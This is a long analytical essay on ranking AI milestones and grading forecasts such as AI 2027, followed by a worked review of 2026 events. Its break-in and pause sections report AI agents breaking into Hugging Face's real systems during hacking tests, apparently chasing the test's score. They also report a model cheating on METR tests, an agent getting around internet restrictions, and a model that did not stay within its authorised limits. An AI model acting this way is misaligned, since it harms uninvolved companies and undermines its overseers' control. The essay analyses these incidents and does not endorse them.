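People who have to make decisions about AI now can't wait ten years for these awards. Only papers that the conference accepted are eligible, so a fall in prices, a product like Claude Code or a pause in training can't win. The judges also know what happened after each paper was published, so their choices are good evidence of what became important, but not of what people could have recognised at the time.

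The online forum LessWrong uses a shorter delay. Each winter its members nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year, so even the newest have had about a year to prove useful or mistaken. The same delay would suit a list of AI milestones. A review of 2025 written in December 2026 could have given Claude Code the prominence it deserved, and its author would have known that R1's successors had not caused a similar stir. It would still have been too early to recognise an advance whose importance emerged as slowly as the Transformer's.

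How long to wait before ranking a milestone depends on whether it matters as a sign of progress or as a cause of it. A sign provides most of its evidence once outsiders have confirmed the result and compared it with the trend, and waiting longer mainly increases hindsight bias. A cause takes longer to judge because its effects have to happen first. A year-end list could rank the signs immediately and leave the possible causes unranked, with a date for revisiting them.

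Checking old lists also helps readers judge how reliable new ones are likely to be. Suppose a magazine named ten milestones three years ago. Its editors now think that only four of them mattered, and that the list left out two others that did. The list included four of the six important events, but six of its ten entries were mistakes. Readers would then have reason to expect that about half of this year's list, or more, will turn out not to matter.

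This works best if the list gives a reason for each entry, because an event can turn out to be important for a different reason from the one given. Britz's reason for including the Transformer, given in a single sentence, was largely correct. He cited its low training cost, and efficient training is a large part of why companies could later build such large models with it.

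## Grading a year against forecasts written before it

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, thought that in past years she had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated how useful AI would be, but she couldn't check because she hadn't written down clear predictions. She wrote some down in December 2024 and graded them a year later on the blog Planned Obsolescence. This time she had erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much progress on most benchmarks and far too little revenue.

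Written forecasts limit hindsight because they record what would have counted as surprising before anyone knew the outcome. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance can't easily claim afterwards that it was bound to happen. But a forecast has to be specific enough to grade, so it should state:

- the event, with any threshold as a number
- the source that will settle whether it happened
- the probability that it will happen
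- the date by which it has to happen

When the date comes, the forecaster grades every item. Someone who grades only the memorable ones is back to writing an ordinary year-end list.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 mostly follow this pattern. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a result under 15 hours and a 20% chance to one over about 40. A result of 20 hours would be close to what she expected, while 60 hours would be a surprise, even if it seemed obvious by January.

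She also gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to test this, so no source will show whether the forecast was right.

Even a concrete forecast can be open to dispute. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that by the end of 2026 AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. When she scored ten of her forecasts in August 2026, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she noted that Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps. Whether it played as well as a ten-year-old depends on whether we count finishing the game or finishing it efficiently.

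### What 421 people expected of 2025

Cotra's 2025 predictions were part of a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was much more confident of rapid progress than most people.

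| Measure | Level at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; an expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
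| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, with hacking as the main exception. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them gave and found that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

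The forecasters overestimated progress in programming. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%, because other analyses had found that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's later audit implies that a perfect programmer who didn't know the hidden tests would have scored only about 84%. If so, no model could have reached the median forecast of 88% without knowing those tests, and the forecasters misjudged the test at least as much as they misjudged AI.

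The date of each answer also matters, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A forecast of 40% that was bold before the announcement was fairly cautious after it.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the three companies were probably making about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from that starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error.

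The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts on questions like this. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

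| Would OpenAI raise its rating for this risk? | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's decisions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but the forecasters did underestimate how much models could help non-experts with biological weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. A forecast that depends on a company's ratings should therefore include a rule for what happens if the company changes them.

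People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast these results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups' expectations for benchmarks differed somewhat, but someone who considers benchmarks a poor proxy for HLMI can expect scores to rise fast and still think HLMI is decades away. So an accurate forecast of next year's test scores is little reason to trust the same person's date for HLMI. To distinguish between these views, a survey needs more questions about consequences, such as how many tasks firms hand over to AI entirely.

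Consequences are harder to word as forecasts, though. The poll question about the country's biggest problem counts only people who rank technology first. Millions more people could start worrying about AI without changing the result if they worried even more about prices or immigration.

### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario attaches dates to specific levels of revenue, computing power and test scores, so a grader can measure how far reality has fallen behind it or moved ahead. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a pace, where 100% is as fast as the scenario and 50% is half as fast. If both eventually reach the same level, we can calculate the pace like this:

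pace = time the scenario took to reach the level ÷ time reality took to reach it

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, six months later, so the pace was 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. This is rough because the months are imprecise. If the scenario's date is the end of June, three months after the start of April, the pace was 50%. The project's own figure was 44%, according to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, in the comments on an essay at Second Thoughts.

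When he wrote those comments, a few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations had caught up with the scenario. A private company's official valuation changes mainly when it sells shares, so the grade depends a lot on whether the grader checks just before or just after a sale.

Other predictions did better or worse:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
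| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The project put overall progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the results within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. Treating each prediction separately gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project considers computing power less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but forecasters can avoid the suspicion that they chose an averaging method for its result by choosing it when they write the forecast.

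Mistakes in a forecast can also affect the grade. The time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's 2025 forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on a graph that the project had published with an error in it.

An outside grader and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, disagreed about its programming forecast of 85%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecast "remarkably close" because Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 80% by August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September. The AI Futures Project credited Opus 4.1 with 74.5%. The higher scores may come from runs that gave the models more compute or more attempts. The forecast was for a 13-point gain from 72%, and Opus 4.1 had achieved either 19% of it (2.5 points) or 62% (8 points), depending on which score is used. A forecast of a test score should therefore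 specify the test conditions.

### When the starting point changes

AI's contribution to AI research had the lowest grade, 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of AI 2027, explained at Second Thoughts that he and his colleagues had overestimated the research speed-up at the start, so the grade doesn't mean the speed-up grew only 17% as fast as predicted. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower, and they lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for April.

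A forecaster might think AI makes research 20% faster today and expect the figure to be 30% in a year. Suppose she later learns that the true figure was 12% at the start and 22% at the end. The speed-up rose by ten points, as she predicted. But if she grades herself from her original estimate of 20%, she will calculate a rise of only two points and conclude that progress was 20% as fast as she predicted.

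The low grade shows that AI was further behind the scenario than its authors had realised, and the high grade shows that progress from there was about as fast as they expected. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will reach a certain speed-up needs both the corrected level and the rate. Readers easily confuse the two. The essay at Second Thoughts took the figure to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland corrected this by writing that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted. That would make it 83% of the prediction, which doesn't fit Kokotajlo's explanation either.

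In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 again, found that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% to extrapolate. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so AI would take over coding in December 2027. At 75% they become 28, which moves the date to August 2027.

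The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that AI progress accelerated. The project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. It had also begun to estimate the research speed-up from public and internal models separately. To measure a change in pace, a grader would need to apply the same rules to the same kinds of prediction both times.

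Qualitative predictions are harder to combine. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by an outside grader, divides the AI 2027 scenario into 53 predictions and counts 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 4 are behind, 13 are "emerging" and 9 can't be tested yet. If we leave out the last two groups, the share rises to 27 of 31, or 87%. Whether the scenario seems half right or mostly right therefore depends largely on what "emerging" means.

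### A record of 69 predictions

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions, and the next edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that have come due. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

The treatment of partial hits matters most for the latest batch of predictions, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They never edit a prediction's wording after publication, and they publish a reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute it.

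One recent prediction counted as correct was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The State of AI Report counted it because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came first on a web development ranking in July 2026, and acknowledged that this was not a lead in AI overall. The result fits the prediction's wording, but it is not evidence that China would catch up in general.

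The authors don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so it is hard to judge whether a 48% hit rate is good. They argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely. If they had given each event a 20% chance, they would have expected about 14 hits, and the actual 33 would mean they had been far too cautious. If they had given each an 80% chance, they would have expected about 55, and 33 would be a poor result.

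Their misses often came from getting the date wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, which was fair because the deadline was part of the prediction, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. For someone who wants to know which developments matter, a prediction that comes true three years late is much more useful than one that never does. Regrading old misses after five years and publishing both results would be worthwhile.

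The predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, counting partial hits as half. But geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so turning one miss into a hit would raise either score to 63%.

### Two readings of one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Because it is an essay rather than a list of forecasts, graders have to decide which statements to count as forecasts and what each one means.

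Jamie Harris had Claude check Aschenbrenner's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) identified revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go. The objection has some force, because if revenue kept growing at the 2025 rate of 4.8 times a year, $60 billion at the end of March would become about $89 billion by the end of June. That would still be a miss, but a small one for a forecast made two years ahead.

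Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the essay treats AGI as a political event as well as a dated forecast. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, so a grader must decide whether to count political predictions as well as technical ones. The number of predictions also depends on how the grader divides the text. "AI companies will spend vast sums on data centres and the power to run them" could be one correct prediction or two. A total therefore means little unless the graders first agree on a list of claims. They could then each grade the list independently and publish the items they disagree on.

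Writing the definitions before the deadline avoids some of these disputes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for Anthropic's prediction that very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. It listed abilities that such AI should have, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. It would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. The test is lenient, because a single ability would be enough to avoid that verdict, but Anthropic's staff can object to it before anyone knows the result.

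People sometimes grade their own forecasts strictly. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that Jessica Taylor made in 2023 about a word puzzle that language models couldn't solve. She wouldn't have been surprised if models solved that exact puzzle, but she thought they would probably still fail at something similar that was easy for people. The forecast was vague enough that she could have defended it almost indefinitely, but she marked it as false and wrote that she had underestimated progress.

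### How far an event moves the forecasts

Another way to judge an event is to see how much people change their forecasts when it happens. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, publishes a median date for AGI. We can record that date just before a major release and again two weeks later. Suppose it moves three months earlier, from January 2033 to October 2032. If the median typically moves by two months in any two weeks, that shift is only slightly unusual.

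On 4 September 2026, just after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and declared that it had crossed the AGI threshold, the Metaculus median was February 2033, according to a reader's comment at the AI Futures Project (2026). The typical forecaster there evidently didn't accept OpenAI's claim under the site's own definition. But a single median doesn't show how much the forecast changed, so we can't use it to judge how much Astra mattered. A before-and-after comparison would also have problems, because many users don't update their forecasts promptly, and those who expected a strong model had already allowed for it.

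Individual forecasters can explain why they changed their forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. His main reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster, which is a trend across a series of results rather than the effect of one release. During 2025, he and his colleagues had moved their dates later.

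Forecasts can also change because forecasters change their method. In its August update, the AI Futures Project added two new ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programming and the other on revenue. It also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, without government intervention to slow it. Forecasters would have to run the old model on the new data to isolate the effect of events.

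Financial markets offer a measure of investors' expectations about AI that doesn't depend on what they say they believe. Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone much richer, and even less if they expect it to kill everyone. Either belief should force borrowers to offer higher interest rates, raising the yields on long-term bonds, which are the returns investors demand for lending over many years.

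*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compared US bond yields before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this suggests that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. If each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer, we would expect yields to have risen.

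Bond yields are noisy, however, because they also respond to inflation, central banks and wars. If a yield typically moves by 0.05 percentage points a day, it will move by about 0.19 points over 15 trading days even if nothing happens in AI, so a fall of 0.1 points after one release means very little. If the periods don't overlap, averaging over 15 releases reduces the typical random movement to about 0.05 points, and an average fall of 0.1 points would be worth noticing. The method can thus reveal something about model releases as a group but hardly anything about a particular one. It can also miss the effect of a release that investors expected, since yields may have moved weeks earlier, when the rumours began.

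## A worked review of 2026

Four events of 2026 are obvious candidates for a year-end list: the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AI's results in mathematics, a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing, and the pauses in training that followed. We can test each one for accuracy, trend, kind and consequences. Verdicts reached in the same year are provisional, so we should say how confident we are in each and what could overturn it.

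### Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate came from an outside evaluator, which counts in its favour. But 16 hours is also the limit of what METR can measure reliably, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Measurements are least exact at the top of the scale because, when METR introduced this set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take.

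The previous record was about 12 hours, from Claude Opus 4.6 roughly two months earlier. Here is how Mythos Preview compares with a trend that doubles every 131 days, depending on its true horizon:

| True horizon | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Time the trend allows for them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | none (below the old record) | none | behind the trend |
| 16 hours | 0.4 | 54 days | about a week late |
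| 55 hours | 2.2 | 288 days | more than 7 months early |

The interval therefore runs from a step backwards to a large jump. *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trend and follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a horizon above 16 hours, so a model this strong can't count for or against the trend.

Forecasts from before the measurement don't settle the matter either. A month before METR published, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a time horizon of 16 hours, using the relationship between general capability scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. That matches METR's figure of "at least 16 hours", but METR would have reported the same figure for a much stronger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, and pointed out that Mythos Preview had completed two of three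 AI research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are very few, and 87 hours is above the top of METR's interval, but the upper end of that interval is unreliable.

A model that merely kept up with the trend in 2026 may have improved more than its predecessors did. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that starts in 2023 includes several easy doublings.

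Whatever its size, the gain looks like a difference in degree. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Mythos Preview did longer ones. Work inside companies is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Sixteen minutes of that employee's time could then correspond to up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, which is much closer to 4 hours.

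Mythos Preview's time horizon is a sign of progress, and we can be fairly confident that the model was among the best of its time at this kind of work. But we should have little confidence in any claim that it was early or late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of 50 hours or more for Mythos Preview on tasks like these, with a narrow interval, would mean the model was more than half a year early.

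### Mathematics

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September, after GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98% on the corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The best single-attempt score had risen from 4% to 12% during 2025. If the odds of solving a problem had kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, as they did in 2025, the score would have reached 98% about four years later than it did. A straight line of eight points a year would put it about ten years later, but that is a poor model for a score that can't exceed 100%. One year is little evidence for a trend, and correcting the problems may have raised the scores, but the result was still earlier than the trend predicted unless these errors are very large.

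OpenAI made its larger claim on 8 September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. In their solution, a fluid that starts at rest develops a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it by far the most important proof an AI has produced, if it holds up.

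Whether the result holds up depends on three checks, the first of which is whether the logic is valid. OpenAI published the proof both as a 166-page paper and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean check succeeded. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the paper.

Another problem is that the Lean proof is not the argument in the paper, as a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI suggests that its models may have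 found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but readers of the paper may not be studying the argument that the computer checked.

The last check is whether the agents solved the intended problem. The official wording accepts a proof either that smooth flows always stay smooth or that they can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that they can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, says the proof is eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". The proof may be a degenerate solution for someone who wants to know how an undisturbed fluid behaves, but it isn't one as a test of AI, because the version with a force was also unsolved and very hard.

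We know how hard the problem was partly because other people were working on it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a similar approach with the help of language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a force. Scientific American calls this a key step toward Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The same result might therefore have come within months without OpenAI. The Week's *Proof* relays an accusation that OpenAI's proof took from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

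More followed in October. These were the results and their state of verification by November:

| Result | What outsiders can examine | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Scores on problems with known answers | Epoch AI accepts that AI has solved the whole set |
| Navier–Stokes | The paper and the Lean code | Lean accepts the code, which differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | The manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors |
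| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | The model's output | Experts have begun to study it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (26 October) | Nothing | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |

The manuscripts cover hundreds of problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who thought one result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. The number 722 is hard to interpret, because we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the agents failed to solve. Some of the problems may also have been easier than they sound, as with the Erdős problems.

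These results changed mathematics more than they changed AI. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter against how companies were approaching mathematics, and OpenAI helped set up a group of mathematicians to advise it. But none of the theorems obviously makes it easier to build a better model, so they belong on the list as a sign of AI progress. Confidence is high that the Navier–Stokes result is correct in the version with a force, and moderate that AI's mathematical ability is years ahead of the 2025 trend.

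A mistake in how the Lean code states the problem would undo the first judgement, and many errors among the manuscripts without Lean proofs would weaken the second. According to TVP World, the Clay Institute's formal verdict requires publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny, so even with quick publication it would come in late 2028 or later. It may never come, because OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

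### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face itself had disclosed the attack, and OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on it in August, so the basic facts are better established than those of most test results. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

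The incident showed more about control than about ability, since models had already beaten forecasts on hacking tests in 2025. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated within METR's tests, but in this incident a similar focus on the score harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

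The trend test can't be applied here, since nobody has a series of comparable incidents to extrapolate. This also wasn't the first case. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The number of agents acting together was new, but that may be only a difference in degree.

The incident matters more for its consequences. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and strengthened its controls. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading developers to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes his call as a response to the year's hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

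Some of this might have happened without the break-in, since Anthropic's breaches became public only two weeks after the one at Hugging Face and could have set off a similar debate. But Anthropic may have examined its old tests more closely because of what had happened at OpenAI, and without that incident its breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer. The break-in belongs on the list as a cause, with moderate confidence, and it mainly affects how safely AI develops. By July 2027 it should be clear whether the changes lasted. If developers have gone back to their old practices by then and no new rules have followed, the incident was mostly a sign of poor control.

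### Does a pause belong on the list?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused much more of the work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

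Outsiders can see that a release hasn't happened, but they have to take OpenAI's word for what it stopped training. The tests for trend and for kind don't apply, because a pause doesn't demonstrate an ability. The remaining question is what the pauses changed.

The August pause was short. The ECI record is rising by 14 points a year, so two weeks of lost progress amount to about half a point, which is less than some scores have shifted between editions of Epoch AI's table. OpenAI says that training of the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof began on 28 August, the day the hold ended. The model produced the proof eight days later. If this was the run on hold, the pause delayed the year's most famous AI result by a few weeks at most.

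A pause at one company also delays the field by less than the length of the pause. Suppose OpenAI would have reached some level of ability on 1 June, and Anthropic on 15 June. If OpenAI pauses for a month, it reaches that level on 1 July, but Anthropic still reaches it on 15 June, so the field is delayed by two weeks. If Anthropic was going to be first anyway, OpenAI's pause causes no delay. Anthropic seems to have kept going, since METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

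The pauses belong on a list of milestones, although most readers expect such a list to contain steps forward. A list of causes that includes only events that speed AI up will make transformative AI look closer than it is. Pauses can also make later models safer if the extra safeguards work, even if those models arrive on schedule.

The pauses are weak evidence about ability too. A company that gives up revenue because its model doesn't stay within limits presumably believes the model is capable enough for that to matter. But it might also pause to reassure regulators or the public after an embarrassing incident.

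So the pauses belong on the list as a cause that slows progress, but with low confidence that they slowed it by more than a few weeks. OpenAI's next major release will help settle this. If its score is on the old trend line, the pauses probably had little effect. They would look far more important if they set the precedent for a rule that binds every leading developer, because then no rival could make up for the lost progress.

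### A stronger candidate from November

METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, published on 5 November, may matter more than any of the four events above. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They found that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

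Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That share would mean AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

A speed-up of 1.6 would still be larger than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Forecasters quickly revised their predictions afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who that spring had put his median date for an automated coder in mid-2028, wrote that an intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz thought many of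 these forecasters were only making revisions they should have made months earlier, and that some were overreacting.

There are good reasons not to move as far as Kokotajlo did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledges that the index measures easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the faster pace. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's 80%, and readers can't resolve the disagreement without the redacted data.

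If the list had room for only four entries, this study should replace Mythos Preview's time horizon. Both are evidence about the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the study draws on several models, including unreleased ones, while the time horizon is a single measurement at the limit of its test. The study can also be checked later. METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that, so by November 2027 the pace should be at least as fast as it was in October 2026. If it is slower, METR either missed an obstacle or mistook a temporary speedup for a lasting one.

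### The table

| Event | Sign or cause | Verified? | On or off trend? | Kind or degree? | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's time horizon | Sign | Only as a rough lower bound | Can't tell | Degree | Early 2027 |
| AI in mathematics | Sign | Partly; Navier–Stokes has passed Lean | Ahead, by an uncertain amount | Disputed | Late 2027 |
| Hugging Face break-in | Cause, and a sign of weak control | Yes, by several organisations | No trend to compare | Probably degree | July 2027 |
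| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Cause (slows progress) | Mostly OpenAI's word | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | After OpenAI's next major release |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Sign | Yes, with two very different scores | Ahead, on six months of data | Possibly kind | When a new type of test appears |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Sign of a possible cause | No, self-reported | Too few measurements | Degree so far | February 2027 |
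| METR's study of Anthropic | Sign of a possible cause | By METR, but with most key evidence redacted | Ahead (change of slope) | Degree | November 2027 |

Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about the mathematics row. One might call it a difference in kind, because the model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and a month later there were results on hundreds of other problems. Developers also had a new input to scale up, the number of agents working together. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do as much work as one agent running for about 100 years, and unlike a lone agent, they can share partial results with each other along the way.

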